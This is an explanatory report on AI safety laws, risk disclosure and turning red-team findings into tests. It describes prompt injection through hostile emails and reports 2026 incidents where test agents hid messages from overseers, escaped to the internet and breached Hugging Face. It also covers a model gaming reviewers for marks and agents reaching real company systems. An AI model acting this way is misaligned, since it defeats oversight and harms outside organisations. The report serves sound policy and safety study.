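Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a compliance audit, which is different from a second red team. Suppose the shop promised to test its assistant with 1,000 hostile emails before each launch. A compliance auditor would check that it sent the emails and recorded the results, but would not necessarily ask whether the emails were good tests or whether the shop should have tested phone calls instead. Such an audit can catch a company that ignores its own rules, but a company with weak rules can easily pass.

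Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so that they can fix problems early. This is sensible for safety as well as for avoiding penalties, provided the company fixes the problems. Reports from the required audits will go to the state's emergency management agency, along with incident reports and quarterly risk summaries. Carahsoft expects the agency to need new staff and systems to handle so much technical material.

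California's legislators have also considered SB 813, which, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer that chose certification would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. This would have rewarded developers for accepting outside scrutiny, but it could also have protected them after a careless certifier approved a dangerous model. Another bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that accepted reports of misconduct from the public. Neither bill would have required every developer to test a model or publish the results. Neither became law in 2025, and ordinary California bills passed in 2026 take effect in January 2027 at the earliest, so neither was in force in December 2026.

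### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for promises instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

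1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release, and makes sure they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and ensures that the company repairs what they find.

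The second and fourth layers address a weakness in the state laws by making particular people responsible for repairs. The third promises outside assessment more than a year before Illinois requires its first audits. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, including a lenient one, and agree on its own tests.

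The four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, include no duty to publish anything. The auditor's report goes to the board. Here is how the accord compares with the laws:

| Rule | What the developer tests | What it writes | What a regulator receives | What it publishes | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
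| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | Records of tests; signatories add a framework and model reports | Records on request, signatories' reports, serious incidents | Summaries where necessary, from signatories | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, by its own methods | Framework and transparency report | Summaries of internal risks; incidents within 15 days | Framework and transparency report | Yes |
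| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; registration | As in California | No, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | As in California; the auditor writes a report | As in New York, plus audit reports | As in California, plus an audit summary and a redacted report | No, from January 2027 |
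| White House accord | Abilities and behaviour, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Reports to a board committee | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Signed, but voluntary |

The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into laws as the technology develops. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December. The pending FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws.

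Technology companies want one national standard because complying with several is expensive, especially for small firms. Critics answer that states would be unable to correct a weak national standard. One of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed that any state law more protective than the federal one should stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Somebody would have to decide what counts as more protective. For example, if the federal law required yearly audits but allowed 15 days to report an incident, New York's law would be stricter about incidents but more lenient about audits.

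## Does publishing risks change what companies do?

Unlike the White House accord, the state laws make developers publish some of what they know about their risks. That difference matters only if someone acts on what is published. When the online shop announces that an instruction hidden in an email can still trigger a small refund, somebody has to read the announcement and then give the shop a reason to change, or protect people if it doesn't.

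### Five reasons to publish

People who want companies to publish risks have at least five aims in mind, and each depends on different steps:

| Aim | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Pressure to repair | Outsiders notice the risk and know which company has it. They can cost that company sales or reputation, and repairing the flaw costs it less than ignoring them. |
| Informed choice | Customers find the information before they buy, understand it, can compare it with a rival's, and have an alternative they are willing to use. |
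| Evidence for regulators and courts | The document states facts that bear on a legal duty, and someone with the power to enforce that duty reads it. |
| A record of what the company said | The company makes a specific claim on a known date. Someone keeps the original, learns what the company did later, and compares the two. |
| Earned trust | Outsiders can check some of the claims, and the claims of careful companies survive checking more often than those of careless ones. |

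Publishing risks can fail at one aim and still achieve another. The shop's customers may never open its risk record, but a court could still rely on it three years later. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, cites more than 80 cases of lost control that the company itself had reported. A record can also be useful where no law applies. Altman publicly promised evaluators "employee-like access", so when Transluce described its terms, readers could see that the terms fell short.

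Relying on customers to make informed choices puts the heaviest burden on them and does nothing for anyone else. Hugging Face could not have avoided the July attack by comparing system cards, because it had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents.

How much readers can trust a company based on what it publishes depends on whether careless companies can publish the same thing. Imagine that half of all companies are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones but only 30% of the careless ones publish a detailed record that outsiders can check. Then 75% of the companies with such a record are careful, so a reader who sees one has more reason to trust the company. If 90% of both groups publish a vague statement instead, only 50% of the companies that publish are careful, the same as among all companies.

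Researchers in several industries have tested whether publishing risks has achieved its first aim, which is to pressure companies to fix them. The results differ, and the reasons why are a better guide for AI developers than any single study.

### Companies named in an audit

In May 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which calls its product Face++. The audit, Gender Shades, used pictures of members of parliament, with fairly even numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. All three services made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

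On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the companies a version of the paper that named none of them. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference, in percentage points, between a service's error rates for the groups it served worst and best:

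| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |

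All three named companies had released new versions, and darker-skinned women gained the most. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

These results suggest that naming a company makes it act, but the study was not a controlled experiment. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as much as the named companies from a worse start. The researchers did not choose the named companies at random, and five companies are too few to rule out chance differences. The audit also affected Kairos, whose founder responded to it publicly. Within a few weeks, the named companies received a private warning, got bad publicity and learned that their rivals had the same problem, so the study cannot show which of these mattered.

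The timing suggests that the private warning mattered. IBM released its new version 66 days after the researchers wrote to it, and only about two weeks after the newspaper story. It had probably started work before the story appeared, either because it knew publication was coming or because it had planned an update anyway. Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days.

The companies' public responses did not reliably show how much they had fixed. Megvii seemed the least responsive, at least in English-language sources, yet its overall error rate fell the most. Kairos appeared to take the problem seriously, but its service still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for this group on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Both figures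 may be correct, but a customer who saw only IBM's would think the problem was nearly solved.

A company may also fix only what a published test measures. In 2019 NIST examined 189 algorithms, mostly on the separate task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. IBM's effort to collect more varied training images created a new problem, because the company took photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them.

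Civil rights groups and Kamala Harris, then a senator, also cited the audit as evidence in letters to companies and federal agencies. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, at least for a time. These decisions followed mass protests over racial equity, so they can't be credited to the audit alone, but its published measurements made the protesters' demands easier to defend.

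### Do software vendors repair faster?

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the vendor alone or tell the public as well. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, an organisation that passes reports of flaws to vendors. They estimated that public disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that disclosing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

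Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and they responded faster when CERT/CC was involved. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and gave them useful analysis of each flaw. Publicity sped up repairs, but a clear report from a body the vendor already knew seems to have helped too.

The raw data are less encouraging. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws lasted before a patch appeared, using figures for 2001 to 2003 from a related study by the same group, and reported that the curve did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors faster. Both results can be right, because flaws that become public may differ from those that stay private. A researcher may publish a flaw because the vendor ignored a private report, and such a vendor would be slow anyway. A statistical model can adjust for recorded differences, such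 as severity, but not for unrecorded ones, such as whether the vendor ignored earlier reports.

These studies are about twenty years old and cover ordinary software, where an engineer can often find the faulty lines and change them. They are still relevant to the software around an AI model. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, before the public knew about them, so a willing company does not need publicity for every repair. Publication makes more difference when a company would otherwise delay acting on the report.

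### Better scores and sicker patients

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both kinds that November. The death rate among patients who had the operation then fell, and several studies credited the "report cards".

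Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that surgeons had changed which patients they operated on more than how they operated. To test this, they followed elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can decline to operate on a risky patient but can't control who has a heart attack. The study covered about 1.8 million such patients between 1987 and 1994, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in the rest of the country.

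Surgeons in the two states performed more bypass operations after publication, but all the extra ones were on healthier patients. Sicker patients were less likely to receive angioplasty, an alternative that opens a blocked artery from inside. The share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point. Healthier patients gained little, and hospitals spent more on both groups. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among sicker patients, but another did not.

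A published surgical death rate can improve while more patients die. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 800 are fairly healthy and 200 are very ill. Surgery kills 2% of the healthier group and 10% of the very ill, but 20% of the very ill die without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 patients die and the published rate is 3.6%. If they turn away the very ill, the published rate falls to 2%, but 56 patients die.

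Dranove and colleagues explain why surgeons may still have a reason to avoid sicker patients even when the figures are adjusted for illness. Surgeons see warning signs that no database contains, so the adjustment never gives full credit for a hard case. A weak surgeon can also avoid being identified by taking only easy cases, in which skill makes less difference. Good surgeons have reason to fear bad luck too. If each patient has a 3% risk of dying, a surgeon has about an 8% chance of losing at least six of the next hundred, which would at least double the surgeon's published death rate by chance alone. In a survey that the study cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept healthier patients.

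The report cards also did some good, as very ill heart attack patients became more likely to be at teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. The study measured only the first few years, too soon for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve their skills. Its conclusions also depend on just two states and on the assumption that nothing else changed there at the same time. When the researchers compared those two states only with three neighbouring ones, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained.

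Later reviews disagree about the effects of publishing medical results in general. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, say that earlier reviews found mostly positive effects, possibly including fewer deaths, but that the underlying studies varied widely. A Cochrane review of published performance data in health care concludes that publication may make little or no difference to the choices of patients and providers, or to providers' performance. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, find modest improvements but continued avoidance of risky cases, though they selected the studies themselves and did not formally assess them for bias.

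Patients do not seem to have driven whatever improvement occurred. *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a case study of English heart surgery, notes evidence that patients generally do not use published results to make decisions. Their doctors may not either. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes a survey, taken after two decades of publication, in which cardiologists said they did not discuss surgeons' scores with patients. Surgeons apparently changed their behaviour because they feared for their reputations, whether or not anyone used the results to choose between them.

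### When publication leads to repairs

Three conditions help explain why the facial analysis companies repaired their products while some surgeons avoided sick patients:

| Condition | Facial analysis | Software flaws | Bypass surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparable measure | Outsiders gave every service the same photographs | A patch for a given flaw either exists or doesn't | Surgeons could improve their figures by choosing patients |
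| An audience able to act | Business customers, rivals and the press | Customers, who can demand a patch or stop using the product | Patients, who rarely used the figures |
| A repair within the company's power | Retraining on better data | Writing a patch | Surgical skill improves slowly, while turning a patient away is immediate |

When a score is published, a company will look for the easiest way to improve it. AI developers can avoid hard cases, as surgeons did. Two Claude models, for example, avoided errors in OpenAI's tests partly by declining to answer. A ranking based only on wrong answers would reward those refusals and make the developer of a more helpful model look worse. NIST avoided this problem in its public exercise by penalising needless refusals.

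Dranove and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for hospitals, where reports would cover everyone with an illness instead of everyone who received an operation. The online shop could likewise publish its assistant's results for every refund request, including those it refused or passed to a person. The figures would then include honest customers who never got their money.

Readers can act on published risks only if they can choose another supplier or have some power over the company. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers has both, and may ask for test results before it signs a contract. A risk document written for users puts little pressure on the developer, because someone whose employer chose the model can't switch and has no power over the company.

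The third condition is often the hardest for AI companies to meet. Engineers can close the gap between an inbox and a payment tool, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a capable model is not hiding dangerous goals from its testers. A developer under strong pressure to fix a problem it can't fix may look for a test that the model passes. The developer can still delay the release, limit who uses the model or keep the model away from certain tools. A published finding is more likely to lead to one of these steps if it includes the developer's account of which steps it considered and why it chose as it did.

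### The case against publishing

The most obvious danger is that publication helps attackers. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) examines how disclosure affects both attackers and vendors, and a fair assessment has to count both effects. For example, a few thieves who have discovered the shop's refund trick might take £50 a day. If the flaw stays secret and the repair takes 60 days, the shop loses £3,000. If a researcher publishes the flaw at once, the repair might come 29 days sooner, as in the 2006 study, but imitators might raise the loss to £200 a day, so the shop would lose £6,200 in 31 days. Publication would save money only if losses stayed below about £97 a day.

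Coordinated disclosure avoids most of this trade-off. If the researcher gives the shop 30 days' private notice and the shop meets the deadline, it loses £1,500. Publishing the type of flaw without the working email reduces the danger further. Neither measure is enough for findings that remain dangerous after a repair. A method for extracting weapons instructions from one company's model may also work on a rival's model and on downloaded copies that nobody can update. Such details should stay private while they remain dangerous, but the public can still learn that the problem exists.

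Publication can also hurt the most candid companies. Say the shop tests for 200 hours and reports 40 findings, while a rival tests for 10 hours and reports three. A newspaper may call the shop's assistant more dangerous, even though the rival's testers found more problems per hour. Developers may also conclude from the California lawsuit that candor can hurt them.

Standard reporting rules would stop companies from benefiting by withholding their findings, but companies could still benefit from searching less thoroughly. A common test run by outsiders would do more, because a company's score would not depend on how hard it looked for problems itself. Gender Shades named several companies, partly so that each would feel pressure to keep up with the others. Naming several also meant that no company had to admit alone to a problem its competitors shared.

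A third objection is that people write differently when they expect lawyers to read the result. Leivaditis and colleagues describe how surgeons have long reviewed deaths and complications in private meetings meant for learning instead of blame. Few surgeons would speak as freely if a newspaper could print their remarks. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* reports a survey of heart surgeons in which 90% thought individual results should be collected but not made public.

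Companies can publish the facts while keeping the discussion private. The public needs to know whether the repair passed a retest, but not which engineer argued for a lower severity rating. An outsider should check that the public version is fair, as METR could when Anthropic showed it the passages cut from one report. Secrecy also protects companies less than it seems to, because a court can order them to hand over internal records whether or not they published a summary. Staff may therefore write with lawyers in mind even if nothing is published.

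The last objection is that a company may disclose a risk instead of reducing it. The shop could state in its terms of service that the assistant "may process requests incorrectly" and leave the flaw unfixed. If the flaw exposed customers' addresses, they would be left with a risk they could avoid only by shopping elsewhere. The shop could even argue later that customers had accepted the risk.

Publishing the decision together with the risk makes it harder for a company to leave the risk unfixed. If a company discloses that its head of payments accepted a known flaw until 1 July, people can ask on 2 July what happened. But no form of disclosure can force a repair on a company that doesn't mind being asked. Only a duty to reduce the risk can do that, and the EU's AI Act imposes one on the developers of the largest models. The American state laws rely more on developers keeping the promises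 in their own frameworks, so the objection that disclosure can't force repairs applies more strongly to those laws.

### Delayed, tiered and regulator-only disclosure

Companies and governments can also choose when to publish and to whom. Delaying publication makes sense when someone can repair the flaw. The Gender Shades researchers left 52 days between their letters to the companies and the newspaper story. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* presents a mathematical model of this choice, in which a planner sets the protected period before disclosure and a vendor decides how to respond. The length of this period affects both how quickly the vendor patches the flaw and how well. A vendor may block only one wording of an attack and call the flaw fixed if it has just three days, but a three-year period gives it little reason to start work soon.

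The deadline for publication therefore has to be set before anyone knows how embarrassing the finding is. If the company can extend it at will, it can keep the finding secret indefinitely. An intermediary such as CERT/CC can judge whether a request for more time is reasonable. A delay achieves much less when no fix is coming, as with a model's general ability to help with cyberattacks, because there is no natural date on which publication becomes safe.

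Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail. A shop, for example, might send its engineers the email that triggers the flaw, send an outside evaluator the retest results, and publish only the type of flaw and whether it still exists. This avoids helping attackers and protects trade secrets. It fails if the people who could act don't get the detail they need. A regulator can't order a repair from a one-page summary, and customers can't compare suppliers if the public version contains no measurements. The public version should at least list what was left out and who has seen it.

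Disclosing risks only to a regulator best protects candour, but it removes pressure from customers and the press. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards?* (2012) argues that medical report cards improve quality, and lead surgeons to select patients, only when the public can see them. If so, confidentiality prevents both the harm and the benefit. However, the post is a short reading of a few studies, and a regulator that can stop a release needs publicity less than a health department that publishes scores.

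That power is useful only if the regulator uses it. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, concerns about the deaths of children after heart surgery went unaddressed for years, at a time when the profession largely regulated itself. The public inquiry that followed recommended publishing the results of individual consultants. The different forms of disclosure serve the five aims to different degrees:

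| Aim | Delayed | Tiered | Regulator-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to repair | Strong if the deadline is firm | Depends on what the public version contains | Depends on the regulator's powers and willingness |
| Informed choice | Too late for early customers | Possible if the public version has comparable measures | None |
| Evidence for regulators and courts | Yes, after the delay | Yes | Yes for the regulator; others need a legal process |
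| A record of what the company said | Yes | Yes, if someone keeps the full version | Only the regulator can check it |
| Earned trust | Yes | Partly | Only as far as people trust the regulator |

These arrangements work better together. A developer could report a serious flaw to the regulator and other affected companies at once, repair it within a fixed period, and then publish what it found and whether the repair passed a retest. If the developer missed the deadline, the regulator could publish the developer's name and the type of flaw, without the details an attacker would need. Legislators may learn from New York's anonymised annual report which problems are becoming more common, but no company will have to explain its own problems.

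## How does a recorded failure change later designs?

Publishing a finding may persuade a company to fix a flaw in one product, but the flaw can return when the company changes the model. To prevent this, the online shop has to check whether its assistant follows instructions hidden in emails each time it changes the assistant.

### From one finding to a permanent test

An engineer who wasn't involved first repeats the attack from the red team's written record, to check that the record is complete. She then works out what the email has in common with attacks nobody has tried. The assistant treated text from a stranger as an instruction from the shop, and it could make the same mistake with a delivery note, a product review or an invoice. This step takes the most judgement, because a description of the failure that mentions only emails would leave out delivery notes, while "the assistant makes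 mistakes" is too vague to test.

Next, the engineers write, say, 200 messages that cover the whole class. A program sends them to the assistant on a dummy account and checks whether any money has left the account. The engineers add 200 honest refund requests, because an assistant that refuses everyone would pass a test made up only of attacks.

The results help the engineers choose whether to retrain the model to ignore such instructions, add a filter that removes them, or require a person to approve more refunds. Requiring approval works even when the model obeys the thief, but honest customers wait longer for their money. From then on, the shop runs all 400 messages on every new version and treats a worse score as a new finding.

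Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning the results of human red teaming into tests that a company can rerun cheaply. At OpenAI, the testers' prompts become the first examples in these tests, and an automatic grader checks each reply against the behaviour the company wants. A finding can also lead to wider research. After testers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text, OpenAI studied whether one model could encode a message and another could read it.

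### An imitated voice and a disguised picture

Testers heard GPT-4o reply in the user's own voice. This was a danger, because fraudsters could use imitated voices, and also an ordinary product fault, because OpenAI wanted the model to speak only in voices the company had chosen in advance. OpenAI could therefore describe the whole class of failure simply, as any departure from the chosen voice.

OpenAI used the red-team data to develop safeguards and a test that detects such departures. The test does not depend on whose voice the model imitates or why, so it should also catch imitations the testers never heard. OpenAI also reused the recordings, which included many voices and accents, to test the model's abilities and refusals with a wider range of speakers.

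Visual synonyms were harder to turn into a test because OpenAI could not list every innocent-sounding lookalike for a forbidden image. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the company automated part of this work for DALL-E 3. After open-ended red teaming found gaps involving sexual images, self-harm and misleading pictures, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers'. In DALL-E 3, a language model writes the prompt that the image generator receives, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it enough to comply with policy.

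The grader in this test reads only text, so it may approve a request that uses innocent-looking visual synonyms to produce a forbidden image. Ahmad and colleagues also give no scores for later models on this test or the voice test. Their paper is good evidence that OpenAI turned findings into tests, but it doesn't show how well those tests kept the failures from returning.

### Repairing the test and leaving the cause

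The quickest way for a company to improve a model's test score may be to train the model on the test. Suppose the shop retrains its assistant on the 200 hostile messages until it resists 196 of them (98%). A colleague has kept 100 similar messages secret, and the assistant resists only 70 of those. The gap of 28 percentage points suggests that much of the training taught the assistant to recognise particular messages. The secret set also becomes a less reliable test if the engineers keep adjusting the assistant until it passes.

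OpenAI made a more serious mistake of this kind shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs came in May 2026, when agents in training found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. An internal team noticed both in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the improvised message board, but they decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

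In early July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using for messages. Security staff blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. OpenAI then resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new message board, and on 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

The repair dealt with a fault in the service but not with the agents' reasons for looking for a way out. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Training had also rewarded some agents for getting around the limits of their tasks. The leaders who handled the July repair had not grasped what the company's internal team saw in May. Only OpenAI's account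 covers those early signs, because the company limited METR and Redwood to the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company tried to remove the cause of an unwanted habit while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently to earn better marks. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks that had encouraged the habit. If it had only penalised the word "reviewer", the model might have found another way to seek higher marks.

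In April Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to review them, and flagged more than 10% as faulty. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings from its monitors as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use longer than necessary.

To see what faulty tasks do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Before this training, it did not misbehave to the same degree. This is fairly direct evidence that faulty tasks are one cause of such behaviour, though the company ran the simulations itself. Anthropic also had Claude look for ways to reduce such failures, but did not check whether the gains survived extensive further training on other tasks, so it is uncertain how long a repair lasts.

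### How pilots report near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

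The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA brought in NASA, the US space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for most of it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports.

Analysts with aviation experience read each report and may phone the sender for details. They then remove the name and return the identifying part of the form to the sender. They alert whoever can fix urgent hazards, and publish anonymised reports in a database that anyone can search. NASA has received more than two million reports.

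The FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record the violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided that the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and had no violation on record from the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. Separate investigators examine accidents, so the reporting system supplements compulsory investigation.

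AI has no neutral body that does what NASA does for aviation. An engineer who sees an agent escape a test can tell her employer or, in some cases, a regulator, but no such body will take her report, remove her name and warn every other developer. The authorities also haven't made a general promise not to use such reports for punishment. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites cases that the company itself reported, the kind of use the aviation rules are meant to prevent.

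But a copy of the aviation system would not solve the whole problem. A confidential hotline can't collect reports of failures that nobody has noticed. Pilots often realise they have flown too low, whereas Anthropic did not know for months what some of its models had done. A warning about an aircraft also remains useful for years because aircraft of one type stay in service for decades, while an AI company may replace a model within months. A detailed report about a model may also help someone attack it, which is rarely a concern when a pilot describes a confusing chart.

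Immunity is also harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. A pilot who makes a mistake risks dying in the crash, but an AI developer can cause losses that fall entirely on strangers. A more reasonable rule would protect the employee who reports a failure and leave the company liable for the damage.

Even in aviation, the system's effect is hard to measure. People choose whether to report, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or more trust in NASA. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and warning instruments also contributed.

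### Databases and flaw reports for AI

The closest AI counterparts are public incident databases, but the AI Incident Database, open since 2020, and the OECD's AI incidents monitor rely heavily on news reports. They can show which kinds of harm attract attention, but journalists rarely know which model version was running or which safeguards were on, and engineers need both details to reproduce a failure.

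The OECD has two entries that appear to describe the same event, in which a Meta model entered another company's system during a test. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions unauthorised changes to the system, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. An AI wrote the summaries in both entries, and the OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views. Anyone counting entries could count this event twice, and an engineer couldn't tell from the summaries what needed fixing.

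*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report that is closer to what engineers need. People who find a flaw would record, among other things, the system and its version, what happened and how to reproduce it, which policy the behaviour breaks, and who could be harmed. Developers would accept reports of all kinds of flaws, not only security flaws, and offer researchers a safe harbour. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every company whose models might share the flaw. This sharing matters most for learning between companies, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

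The Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* suggests a similar form for near misses by AI agents. It would record the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it, and the effects. Both forms cover facts that engineers could turn into a test and that news summaries seldom include.

There is little public evidence that designers use the databases, but better evidence that they use detailed accounts from other companies. Anthropic, for example, built simulations that drew on the Hugging Face attack and thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. The difference is probably due largely to how the failures are recorded. OpenAI described what its agents were trying to do and why its controls failed, so Anthropic could put its own models in a similar situation.

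### Tests that reached real companies in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was one of several cases in 2026 in which models under test reached systems that had nothing to do with the test. Many of the others happened in tests by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. The models were supposed to find hidden information in a simulated network, and the developers believed that the simulation had no connection to the internet. Here is when each case happened and when the public learned of it:

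| Developer and test | When it happened | When someone noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 in an outside partner's test | January | August | September |
| Anthropic, three other Claude models in Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, Gemini in Irregular's test | May | Unclear | After 5 August |
| OpenAI, its own test (Hugging Face) | 9–13 July, after the first unapproved internet access in May | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
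| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Unclear | By 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, UK AISI's test | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Meta, Muse Spark in Irregular's test | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |

Each disclosure seems to have helped people find the next case. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its own models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

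Two days later, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found all three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the incidents. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as a fictional target.

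Meta made its announcement a week later, covered in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026).

UK AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. OpenAI (2026) notes that the institute had not clearly told them what else they were allowed to do online. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Eurasia Review reports that investigators found no resulting harm. The rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the institute had also switched off some safeguards.

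Irregular's tests are the clearest examples of ones that could have benefited from earlier notice, though this is inferred from the dates and nobody has confirmed it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular later said the cases its customers had disclosed came from one underlying fault in one test scenario. If someone had noticed the January incident and told Irregular within days, the company could have checked its set-up before the tests of Claude in April and Gemini in May. This assumes that the January test had the same fault, which is likely because the same partner built it, but not certain.

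An earlier warning from OpenAI might also have helped. Its staff had seen agents on the internet in late May, about eight weeks before the July announcement. Anthropic started its review two days after that announcement, so a warning at the start of June might have led it to discover the fault that month, too late for the April and May tests but in time for later ones.

UK AISI had much less time. Its test began four days after OpenAI's announcement and one day after Anthropic found its own incidents. If Anthropic had called on 24 July, the institute might have written clearer instructions, but it would have had to act fast.

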